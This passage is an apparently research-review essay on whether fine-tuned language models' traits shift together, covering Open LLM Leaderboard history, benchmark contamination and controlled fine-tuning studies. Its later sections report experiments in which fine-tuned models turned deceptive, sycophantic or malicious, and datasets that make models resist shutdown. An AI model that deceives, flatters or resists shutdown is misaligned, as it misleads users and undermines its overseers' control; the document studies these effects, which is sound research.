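This makes the sample represent the whole family, but it also makes the estimates less precise. By the formula used for models with several listings, the 400 models provide about as much information as 131 chosen entirely at random. A researcher who wants to study typical fine-tunes should therefore test fewer popular models and more random ones.

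Researchers also need to record the date of their sample. *On the Suitability of Hugging Face Hub for Empirical Studies* warns that the Hub changes quickly, and recommends that researchers share the data they used or rely on regular copies of the Hub, such as those from the HFCommunity project. Comparing two dated lists of models would show which ones had disappeared in between. If researchers had already tested the missing models, they could also see whether those models' traits differed from the traits of the models that remained.

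A model's name isn't enough to identify what a study tested. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) point out in *Model Namespace Reuse* that after an owner deletes an account, someone else can register its name and upload a different model at the old address. Models on the Hub are Git repositories, which keep a history of changes, so a researcher can record the exact version.

Sampling weights can't correct for models that had no chance of inclusion, such as those that developers never uploaded. A researcher can only work out how severe the selection would have to be to explain a result. If two traits are unrelated and selection depends only on their sum, losing the 13 per cent of models with the lowest sums is enough to produce a correlation of −0.2 among the rest. A correlation of −0.8 would require losing all but the top 2 per cent.

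## How have leaderboards shaped the variants that exist?

Leaderboards influence which fine-tunes people make as well as which ones researchers study. Developers who want a high rank may train their models for the tests, merge models that already rank well, and neglect anything the leaderboard doesn't measure. Each of these practices can make test scores rise together even if the underlying abilities don't.

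Unequal practice can also hide real correlations between test results. When researchers gave 61 models the same practice before each test, rankings on different tests agreed more closely. But equal practice also removes much of the difference between a fine-tune and its parent, so it suits comparisons of base models better than studies of trait shifts.

### The two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard

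Hugging Face started the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023, after its staff tried to reproduce the scores that developers published for their own models and mostly failed. According to *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, Hugging Face's June 2024 announcement of a new version, many of those scores were published without code or came from prompts chosen to give the model its best chance. On the leaderboard, every model answered the same questions in the same order.

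The first version of the leaderboard ranked models by their average score on six tests. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), a paper on merging models, lists them as ARC (school science), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K (school mathematics).

Hugging Face gave three reasons for replacing these tests. Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Some newer models seemed to have trained on test questions or close copies, and GSM8K and TruthfulQA had ended up in some instruction-tuning datasets. Finally, some tests contained errors. For example, the software for GSM8K treated a colon as the end of an answer, so wordy models lost points they deserved.

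The second version used the six harder tests that Jin and colleagues later analysed: IFEval, BBH, the hardest level of MATH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro. The rankings changed a lot. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news report on the overhaul, found that some models moved as many as 59 places.

Users could submit any model that a stable version of Hugging Face's standard software could load. The leaderboard's first version generally tested models in the order they arrived. The second gave priority to models with the most user votes and to those from developers picked by the maintainers and the community, so its table probably favours well-known models more than the first version's did.

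Hugging Face stopped taking submissions to the leaderboard on 13 March 2025. The next day, burtenshaw announced on the site that it was "completed, retired, dead", and said that having a range of community leaderboards was more sustainable than relying on one company. burtenshaw gave no more specific reason.

Computing power may have been part of it, since the leaderboard ran on spare capacity in Hugging Face's science cluster. In *Are no models being evaluated due to the lighteval/MATH-Hard dataset being unavailable?*, T145 asked about a backlog in January 2025, and the maintainers replied that the cluster was full.

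### How many models, and how many merges?

Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists a total of over 11,000 models. The two tables are consistent with this total: the first version has about 7,260 rows in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, and the second version has 4,576. The number of distinct models is somewhat lower because a model could appear more than once at different precisions or in different versions, according to Hugging Face's *FAQ*.

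The share of merges is less certain. The leaderboard had a separate category for them, but Hugging Face doesn't seem to have published an overall figure. Merges made up 57 per cent of the Qwen2.5-7B relatives that Tamura and colleagues tested, but that is only one family.

Counting the models labelled as merges would also miss fine-tunes of merges, which have merged weights but may carry a different label. These were common enough near the top of the leaderboard for Hugging Face to remark on them. Several leading models had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging.

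### Higher scores without the skill

Test questions can reach a model's training data as direct copies, as paraphrases that a search for matching text won't find, or through datasets derived from a benchmark (*BAITBENCH*, 2026). Developers can also train on different questions that resemble the test, which teaches a model how to take the test. Training on either the test questions or similar ones can create a correlation between two tests.

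Suppose fine-tuning changes two unrelated abilities, each with a standard deviation of 3 points. Half of the developers also train on questions laid out like those in the two tests, which adds 8 points to both scores without improving either ability. The extra points have a variance of 16 on each test and a covariance of 16 between them, so

correlation = 16 / (9 + 16) = 0.64.

If a researcher retests the models with new questions in an unfamiliar layout, the 8 points disappear and the correlation falls to zero. New questions in the old layout would expose memorized answers, but a model that had practised that layout would keep its advantage.

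The same practice can hide a real trade-off. If the two abilities correlate at −0.5, the test scores will correlate at +0.46. The bias reverses if developers specialise. When half practise only for the first test and half only for the second, the scores correlate at −0.64 even if the abilities are unrelated.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) showed how much the layout can matter. They compared base models from before and after November 2023, adjusting for training compute. The newer models had practically no advantage on ARC and HellaSwag, which normally score a model by which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

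The researchers then rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, which lists lettered options and asks the model to pick one. The newer models now led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. When the researchers instead scored MMLU by the most likely continuation, the newer models' lead of about 7 points almost vanished. They conclude that the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily know more.

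### Experiments with leaked data

In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) deliberately leaked benchmark material to four small models. They first leaked the separate training questions that most benchmarks come with, then the exact prompts used in testing, and finally the test questions. The table shows some results for Llama-2-7B, as percentages of correct answers.

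| Extra training material | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC (harder set) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 55.3 | 41.3 | 13.0 |
| MMLU's training questions | 51.6 | 49.5 | 36.5 | 2.4 |
| Training questions for all the tests | 52.2 | 61.1 | 49.5 | 23.9 |
| The same, plus test prompts | 56.0 | 61.2 | 50.3 | 30.2 |
| The same, plus test questions | 96.3 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 37.6 |

Training a model for MMLU alone raised its MMLU score by 9 points and lowered its school mathematics score by 11, which looks like a trade-off between knowledge and mathematics. Training it on the training questions for every test raised its MMLU score by about as much and also raised its mathematics score by 11 points. Someone who wants a high average has good reason to train for every test, so models built for a leaderboard are more likely to show both scores rising together.

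Some of the gain had little to do with the subject of the test. GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model originally trained on very little Chinese, scored 24 per cent on a Chinese reading test. After training on MMLU's questions, which are in English, it scored 40 per cent, probably because it had learned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

After training on data that included the test questions, Llama-2-7B scored close to 100 per cent on multiple-choice tests but solved only 38 per cent of the written mathematics problems in GSM8K. Leaked answers therefore probably strengthen correlations among multiple-choice tests more than correlations between those tests and written mathematics.

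These experiments are old and use small models, but later work also found signs of leaks in released models. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) flagged 42 per cent of the questions in CMB, a Chinese medical test, as leaked to Qwen2-72B. A leak like this in a base model affects the raw scores of all its descendants. Subtracting the parent's score from the fine-tune's removes the effect as long as the fine-tune remembers the leaked answers. If further training makes it forget them, several scores will fall together and the model will seem to have lost several abilities.

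Leaks can also link scores on tests of different abilities. GSM8K and TruthfulQA have little in common, but a model trained on data containing both would improve on both. Jin and colleagues found a chain from truthfulness through general reasoning to mathematics on the leaderboard's first version, and such leaks could account for part of it.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think it is futile to forbid training models for a test, so they propose giving every model the same amount of that training. They fine-tuned each of 56 base models on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics examples before testing it on GSM8K.

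Without this step, the newer models scored 7 points higher than the older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K for the same amount of compute. The step shrank both gaps to half a point. As a check, the researchers trained only some of the older models on the practice material, which produced gaps like the original ones. They then removed those gaps by training all the models on it.

The result is easier to interpret for MMLU than for GSM8K. Rewriting the questions had already shown that the MMLU gap came mostly from their format. But training on hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples probably teaches a model some mathematics, so the newer models' lead on GSM8K may have reflected a real skill that the older models then acquired.

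In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on about 88 per cent of pairs on average, up from 76 per cent.

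The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70 to 86 per cent across all the models, and from 74 to 93 per cent among the Qwen models. If shared practice had created the common factor, one would expect the share to fall. Many of these models came directly from large developers, who had probably prepared them for some tests more than others. Leaderboard fine-tunes aimed at all six tests could well show the opposite bias, but nobody seems to have applied the method to them on a similar scale.

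The adjustment works less well for studying trait shifts because it measures how good a model could become after more training. In one of Zhang and colleagues' question-answering rankings, Gemma-2-9B came first and its instruction-tuned version 17th. After equal training, they ranked first and second. The adjusted ranking helps someone choosing a model to fine-tune, but a study of trait shifts needs to measure the original difference between the two models.

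Giving models equal practice doesn't remove memorized answers either, since only the contaminated model has seen them. It also requires training questions, which many newer benchmarks lack. Practice could also alter the dispositions being tested, because even ordinary fine-tuning can lower refusal and raise toxicity. A safer check for trait shifts is to give the parent and the variant fresh questions in a different format and see whether the correlation remains.

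### Merging the high scorers

Merging can raise scores for legitimate reasons. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged public fine-tunes and tested the resulting models on 16 tasks, many of them from the leaderboard. A merge of several fine-tunes could beat both the base model and the best fine-tune in it. The most successful method added up the fine-tunes' weight changes, and its results improved steadily as the number of models grew.

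But a merge can also inherit leaked test answers. If leaks have raised a model's GSM8K and TruthfulQA scores, merging it with a clean model shrinks both gains in the same proportion, at least if scores change linearly with the merge weights. Across many such merges, the two scores would rise and fall together, so leaks in one model would look like a link between the two abilities.

Averaging two models dilutes the test answers one has memorized only if the other hasn't memorized them too, and high-ranking models were often related. *Language Models are Super Mario* describes a merge of NeuralBeagle14-7B and Turdus, which both descend from Beagle14-7B. There is no particular reason to think Beagle14-7B had memorized any test answers, but if it had, both parents could have inherited them, and averaging would then have preserved them.

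Users could flag a leaderboard model that had trained on test data or copied another model without credit. Excluding flagged models is sensible, but a flag on one model doesn't identify every model derived from it. People are also more likely to investigate a high score than a mediocre one, so contaminated models lower in the table may not have been flagged.

### The pull of a single average

A leaderboard that ranks models by one average encourages developers to look for the easiest points. On the second version, a gain of 6 points on any one test raised the average by 1. By Jin and colleagues' estimates, fine-tuning typically raised the average by 2.3 points through IFEval and 0.6 points through MATH. Developers who wanted a higher rank therefore had a reason to combine instruction data with mathematics data, which may explain part of the link that Jin and colleagues found between the two.

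Hugging Face also changed the incentives when it rescaled scores so that guessing earned 0 and a perfect result earned 100. On a test with four options, where guessing gets 25 per cent, each percentage point above that became worth 1.33 points. The rescaling doesn't change the correlation between two tests for models that score above the guessing rate, but it gives developers more reason to train for some tests than others.

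Kearns suggests that, by the law of large numbers, using many benchmarks should make estimates of ability more reliable even if each benchmark is flawed. This works if the flaws are unrelated. When developers train for all the tests at once, they inflate every score, and averaging over more tests of the same kind won't remove the inflation.

Neither version of the leaderboard measured refusal or toxicity, so a developer could damage a model's refusals while improving its mathematics without losing rank. Few people had any incentive to submit a model that improved at both. If mathematics and refusal shift in opposite directions among leaderboard models, it may be because developers had no reason to protect refusal, and a little extra safety data might have prevented the loss.

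### Do private questions help?

The Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard, a Korean counterpart of the first version, kept its questions secret, which prevents developers from training on them directly. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard* that less than 1 per cent of any test overlapped with any of the three popular Korean training datasets they checked.

That check can't rule out leaks completely, because four of the five Korean tests are translations of public English ones. A model that had memorized the English answers might still score higher on the Korean versions, and a search for matching Korean text wouldn't detect the memorization.

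Correlations between benchmarks can also shift when the test questions are private. In *Understanding LLM Development Through Longitudinal Study*, Park and Kim (2024) followed 1,769 models on the Korean leaderboard for eleven months. The correlation between the leaderboard's versions of TruthfulQA and HellaSwag was 0.01 in the early months and 0.5 over the whole period. They attribute the change to the arrival of stronger models, especially those with at least seven billion parameters.

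The top scores on these two tests also rose faster than those on the other three, both reaching 80 within about six months. If a researcher pooled early models that did badly on both tests with later models that did well on both, the scores would correlate even if they were unrelated within any one month. Researchers should therefore compare variants from the same period as well as the same family.

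Keeping the UGI Leaderboard's questions private makes them harder to memorize, but developers can still tune models for its main score, which penalizes refusals. The easiest way to rank higher is to take a knowledgeable parent model and remove its refusals. If many developers do this, willingness to answer and knowledge will be correlated in the models' raw scores because of what the ranking rewards.

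Repeated submissions can also make a secret test less reliable. *BAITBENCH* points out that developers who query a test often enough can learn about it from their results. A developer who submits twenty variants and builds on the best one is fitting the test, even without seeing its questions.

### What the leaderboard preserved

Despite these problems, the Open LLM Leaderboard is a better source than the scores developers choose to report. Hugging Face ran the tests itself under the same conditions for every model. It also published each model's individual answers alongside its total scores, which let Tamura and colleagues study results question by question.

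The Open LLM Leaderboard also kept many results that developers would have had little reason to advertise. Low-scoring models stayed in the table, and a public file recorded the status of each submission, including failed ones. Chatbot Arena, by contrast, let some companies test variants privately and publish only the best. The Open LLM Leaderboard's record still has gaps, because developers could ask Hugging Face to remove an old entry before submitting an updated model.

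Testing every model the same way can produce systematic errors, as with the colon in GSM8K. Several models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored zero on that test but did quite well on the harder MATH problems. In a study of the leaderboard's first version, these scores would have made one family look unusually weak at mathematics for its general ability. People could find the cause because the results were public and came from a known procedure.

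Nothing on Hugging Face has fully replaced the leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards and Evaluations* describes two current alternatives. Model pages can display official benchmark scores if someone has published results in the model's repository, and users run their own leaderboards for particular purposes. A commenter replying to burtenshaw complained that the remaining leaderboards mostly cover large providers and leave independent developers with nowhere to compare their models.

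The old tables are still available, but they contain no models released after March 2025. To learn whether the same abilities change together in newer model families, researchers will have to test the variants themselves or combine scores from sources that used different methods.

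## Do the same traits move together when models are fine-tuned under control?

Some traits also move together in controlled fine-tuning, but often less strongly than on the Hub. Training two Qwen models to follow instructions also raised their mathematics scores slightly, but the same training did not raise those of a Llama or a Gemma model. General ability and safety fell together in a small sample of public fine-tunes, but were not consistently linked in a much larger experiment.

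The best experimental evidence that traits shift together is about dispositions that studies of the Hub have hardly measured. Training a model only on bad advice or insecure code can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. Even then, two models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour may misbehave quite differently.

### Teaching instructions and testing mathematics

The most stable link in the leaderboard analysis ran from instruction following to mathematics. If the link is causal, training a model only to follow instructions should also make it better at mathematics. Jin and colleagues tested this by training four base models themselves.

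The training prompts were roughly 500 instructions from IFEval, the leaderboard's test of instruction following. IFEval has no reference answers, so GPT-4 wrote them, prompted to be concise and leave out explanations. The researchers trained each model on this data for three passes and retested it on all six benchmarks. The table gives percentage scores on IFEval and the hardest MATH problems.

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | MATH before | MATH after | MATH gain implied by the leaderboard |
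|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 50 | 23 | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 | 55 | 29 | 32 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 63 | 13 | 12 | |

The last column follows from the leaderboard weights. The instruction-following factor counts each IFEval point as 0.93 and each MATH point as 0.77. If w is the weight from that factor to mathematics and the other four scores stay the same, a gain of g points on IFEval implies a mathematics gain of

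0.93 × w × g / (1 − 0.77 × w).

For Qwen2.5-7B, w is 0.59, so a one-point gain on IFEval should come with a gain of about one point in mathematics. Gemma-2-9B has no entry because it wasn't one of the four base models in the main analysis.

Mathematics improved in both Qwen models but not in Llama or Gemma. (A summary of the work by Jin and colleagues also mentions a gain for Llama-3-8B, but their table shows no change.) As on the leaderboard, the effect was stronger for Qwen than for Llama, but even the Qwen gains were less than a third of what the weights imply.

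The IFEval gains are probably inflated, since the models trained on prompts from the test. If the real improvement in instruction following was only a third as large, the Qwen results would roughly fit the leaderboard weights, but Llama-3-8B should still have gained about 4 points.

The rest of the leaderboard link most likely comes from bundled training data. After training, Llama-3-8B scored 50 per cent on IFEval, close to the 53 per cent average of its instruction-tuned variants on the leaderboard. But it still scored only 5 per cent on MATH, where those variants average 11 per cent, even though Jin and colleagues had already excluded variants that specialise in mathematics.

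The leaderboard graph's prediction that instruction following has no effect on general reasoning held up better. In the experiment, BBH scores moved by no more than 3 points and MMLU-Pro scores by no more than 1. The researchers also tried to raise general reasoning by training on BBH, but scores on the same BBH questions improved only marginally, so the supposed effect of general reasoning on the other two abilities remains untested.

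### Better mathematics or better formatting?

Jin and colleagues warn that some of the gains after fine-tuning may come from following instructions better, such as giving answers in the required form, rather than from better mathematical reasoning.

This is plausible because the training replies are short and have no explanations. They give a model little chance to learn how to solve competition problems, but they could teach it to put an answer where the marking software expects one.

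Suppose Qwen2.5-7B could already solve 28 per cent of the problems but lost 5 points, or about one correct answer in six, to bad formatting. If Llama-3-8B had lost the same share, fixing its formatting would have raised its score only from 5 to 6 per cent, which would be easy to miss. The same fix would have raised Gemma-2-9B's score from 13 to 16 per cent, but it fell by a point. Formatting can explain all four results only if Gemma's answers were already formatted correctly.

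A simple check would be to re-mark all the answers and accept a correct result wherever it appears in the reply. If the Qwen gains then disappeared, they would have come from formatting. Jin and colleagues don't report such a check.

A third possibility is that fine-tuning changes a model's reasoning style, which is more than a change in formatting but less than new knowledge. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, an analysis of fine-tuned models on 2024 AIME problems, found that progress from easy to medium problems required such a change. A small training set can produce it, but probably not if the replies in the set are terse.

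### How much depends on the random seed?

Jin and colleagues report one trained model per base, so it isn't clear how much their results would vary if they repeated the training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* measured this variation for safety by repeating each training run with five random seeds, the numbers that determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. It saved every model after each of five passes through the data, for 150 versions in all.

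The safety test, SORRY-Bench, has 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. In the most extreme case, after four passes through Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73 per cent of them with one seed and 82 per cent with another. Some of this gap comes from the test, because the models' responses were generated partly at random. With 440 requests, that randomness has a standard deviation of at most about 2 points, so five tests of the same model would typically span less than 5 points.

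A range of 9 points across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4. The difference between two datasets would then have a standard error of about 5.5 points with one run each, or 2.5 with five runs each. Most of the other cases varied less than this one, and compliance rose above the starting model's level for both models and both datasets.

Seeds can also affect correlations between traits. For public variants of one parent,

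total covariance = covariance between recipes + average covariance between runs of the same recipe,

where a recipe is a particular combination of data and settings. Suppose an unlucky seed damages a model slightly, lowering both its ability and its refusal rate. The second term will then be positive, even if the choice of data has no effect on either trait. Few developers upload repeated runs, so the Hub rarely allows an estimate of this term, but any experiment with several seeds can provide one.

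To separate the effect of the training data's content from the effect of training itself, the researchers also trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the questions in Dolly and Alpaca. Compliance with harmful requests rose much less than after training on the original answers, and it fell after one pass through the Dolly questions. Most of the loss of safety therefore came from the content or format of the original answers. This is hard to check with public fine-tunes because few developers upload such a control.

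### Does safety fall when ability falls?

Among the eleven public variants in *Safety Direction Adapter*, safety and general ability tended to fall together (correlation 0.77).

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar link under controlled conditions. They generated 1,000 harmless questions and answers in English, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned six small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on each language separately, using three random seeds and either one or three passes through the data. They tested 357 models in total, including the original models and some extra runs at other settings.

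The same material had very different effects. Gemma-3-1B often complied with twice as many harmful English requests after training, but Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer after training in any language except Chinese. Gemma-3-4B's compliance with English requests hardly changed after training in English, but it complied with four times as many Portuguese requests after training in Portuguese.

The researchers compared these changes with changes in general ability, measured by a shortened version of MMLU. Compliance rose with ability in Gemma-3-1B and, more weakly, in Llama-3.2-3B. In Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose as ability fell. In the other three models, compliance generally fell while ability rose or stayed the same. The researchers conclude that changes in safety are largely independent of changes in ability.

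The experiment doesn't directly contradict the results from the public variants. Seven of those eleven variants belong to the Llama-3.2-1B family, and that model showed the same pattern in the experiment. The results conflict on whether the pattern holds for other base models. Some of the experimental findings also describe average changes, which don't show whether the versions that lost the most ability became the least safe. A short ability test adds noise that could hide part of a real link.

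The two samples also differ in how much general ability the models lost. The public variants lost an average of 9 points, whereas safety in the experiment varied widely even when ability was stable. If the link between ability and safety comes mainly from models that lost a lot of ability, it should be stronger on the Hub than in an experiment that trains every model the same way.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that damaged models can create a false link between traits. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, with four adapter settings and five passes through the data. Two of the datasets required single-letter or single-word answers, and some models began to answer everything that way, including harmful requests.

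Incoherent replies help no one, but Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged many of them unsafe. Qwen3-4B therefore appeared more harmful as its replies became less coherent. *Safety Direction Adapter* uses a majority vote of three judges, which reduces the risk of such errors unless the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

The link between safety and accuracy on the trained task can change direction even within a single training run. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, accuracy rose throughout for nearly all the models, while safety generally worsened during the first two passes and then improved. Public variants whose developers stopped early could therefore show a trade-off that would have disappeared with longer training.

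### Are refusal, harmfulness and toxicity one trait?

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared two common measures of safety: how often a model complies with a harmful request, and how often Llama Guard judges the reply to be harmful. They used models trained on Alpaca, whose longer answers made incoherence less of a problem, but the two measures still didn't agree well.

A reply can comply with a risky request but explain the dangers and leave out the details that would help someone cause harm. Such a reply would count as compliance, but a judge of harmfulness might well consider it safe. If fine-tuning makes these replies more common, a model can refuse less often without producing more harmful text.

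Toxicity can also change separately from compliance with harmful requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* measured how toxic models' replies were when they complied with requests for hate speech. After training on Dolly, both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-1B complied with more harmful requests overall. Mistral's hate speech replies became clearly more toxic, but the average toxicity of Llama's changed much less. The study measured toxicity in only one training run per model, so the difference between the two could partly be due to the random seed.

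The public fine-tunes show a similar pattern. The 2024 toxicity study included two variants with refusals removed; one became considerably more toxic and the other hardly changed. Both kinds of evidence suggest that a correlation with "safety" depends on which of these traits a study measured.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the clearest experimental case of many dispositions changing at once. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

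In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and to write three answers to each question, one correct, one with an obvious mistake and one with a subtle mistake. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, with three seeds, and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts.

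Every set of wrong answers made the model misbehave broadly, while the correct answers did not. Subtle mistakes had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. The correct and incorrect datasets had the same questions, so the wrong answers must have caused the difference. Car advice doesn't directly teach a model to recommend robbery, so this is spillover rather than the result of training data that bundled the two behaviors.

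Loss of refusals doesn't explain the effect. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before training on bad advice, it scored only 7 per cent on their measure of misalignment, so lacking refusals had not made it malicious. Afterwards it misbehaved about as much as the ordinary version did after the same training, even though it had no refusals to lose.

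The researchers also found a possible mechanism. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find which features fine-tuning on bad advice had strengthened. One, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on text by morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. A single feature that influences many kinds of reply would explain why those replies change together.

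About 200 harmless examples were also enough to fully suppress the effect in a model trained on insecure code. An ordinary fine-tune of a misaligned parent model on the Hub might therefore improve several dispositions at once, even if its developer didn't intend that.

### Eight kinds of misbehaviour

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) studied whether emergent misalignment is one trait or several. They trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause it, producing 104 fine-tunes. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours: deception, sycophancy, discrimination, hallucination, abusive content, hostility to humans, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

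The test leaves out items from the same field as the training data, so a model trained on insecure code gets no credit or blame for writing malware. Twelve of the 13 datasets also have a control with the same prompts and good answers, and training on these controls had almost no effect. For each behaviour,

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceives in 20 per cent of its replies before training and 60 per cent after, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, or half of the possible increase. The next table gives each model's average over the 13 datasets. The last two columns are changes in percentage points.

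| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content | General ability | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.64 | −6.7 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.28 | −1.7 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.17 | +1.0 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.08 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.11 | −5.9 | +3.8 |
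| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 | +0.6 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.03 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

Misbehaviour rose in seven of the eight models, sometimes without a loss of ability or a drop in refusals. Qwen3-8B became slightly more capable on average, and two Gemma-3 models refused more often. Deception was already common before training, at 46 to 70 per cent, so its large shifts correspond to smaller rises in percentage points. For example, a shift of 0.4 from a starting rate of 60 per cent is a rise of 16 points.

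Some behaviours seem more closely linked than others. Across the eight models' averages, shifts in dangerous content and abusive content correlate at 0.98, while shifts in deception and sycophancy correlate at 0.45. The 95 per cent interval for the deception and sycophancy correlation runs from −0.37 to 0.88, so the data are consistent with no correlation or a strong one. Both correlations also mostly reflect how easily different starting models change, rather than how the behaviours shift among variants of one model.

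Most earlier studies measured emergent misalignment by a single rate, the share of bad answers to a few open-ended questions. Across the 104 fine-tunes, the rate on the usual eight questions correlated at 0.84 with the average of the eight behaviour shifts, so it measures the overall amount of misbehaviour fairly well but is much less informative about the kind of misbehaviour.

Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates. In 68 per cent of these pairs, the shifts for at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Models trained on insecure code averaged a rate of zero on the eight questions, even though their discrimination shift was 0.18. A study of public fine-tunes that used only this rate would have classed them as unaffected.

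Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so random seeds account for some of these differences. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may also reflect the training method, because the adapter left an important part of 48 of the model's 64 layers unchanged. Full fine-tuning might have had more effect.

### Can ordinary data have the same effect?

The datasets in these experiments are mostly artificial, and few developers would deliberately train a model on thousands of wrong answers. Wang and colleagues found weaker effects with human-written data. Models trained on it became broadly misaligned only if they were also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Emergent misalignment may therefore be uncommon among public fine-tunes.

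In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to create 6,575 small datasets that look fairly ordinary but each cause one of eight unexpected behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. Many of the datasets had the same effect on other model families, although the search used only a small Qwen model.

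Machine-learning researchers who read 64 of these datasets correctly predicted a resulting behaviour in 63 per cent of trials, where chance was 50 per cent. A leading language model was right in 86 per cent. So even if all training data were disclosed, a person reading it would not always be able to recognise spillover.

These datasets show that ordinary-looking data can have such effects, but not how often it does, because Ye and colleagues searched for side effects and kept the cases where they found them. They also cite an unintended case, in which business-skills data used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest.

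### Weighing experiments against the Hub

Controlled experiments are better than public Hub models for isolating a dataset's effect on a model, but they cover a narrower range of training. Most of these experiments used low-rank adapters and started from a developer's official model, whereas some public variants have been through many rounds of training.

The correlation between traits on the Hub also depends on how many developers use the recipe that shifts them. Suppose two kinds of misbehaviour are unrelated among most variants, with a standard deviation of 3 points each, but one kind of training data raises both by 30 points. By the same formula as for broken models, the correlation is 0.50 if 1 per cent of developers use those data and 0.09 if 0.1 per cent do. The effect on each model trained on those data is the same either way, so we can't calculate the experimental effect from the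 correlation, or the correlation from the effect, without knowing the share of developers who use them.

None of these experiments retrained a set of public fine-tunes on their published data, which would be the most direct comparison. A researcher could start from the same parent models, use the same settings for every dataset, and check whether the trait shifts correlate as strongly as they did among the originals. A weaker correlation would suggest that differences in settings, or the choice of which versions to upload, contributed to the original correlation.

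Several dispositions can't be compared yet. *Safety Direction Adapter* reports no score for deception or sycophancy, and the toxicity study of public variants didn't measure refusal. The code for EMERGE is public, so researchers could run its tests on variants from the Hub and on their parent models. But they would need to know each variant's training domain to leave out the right test items, and most uploaders don't name their training data.
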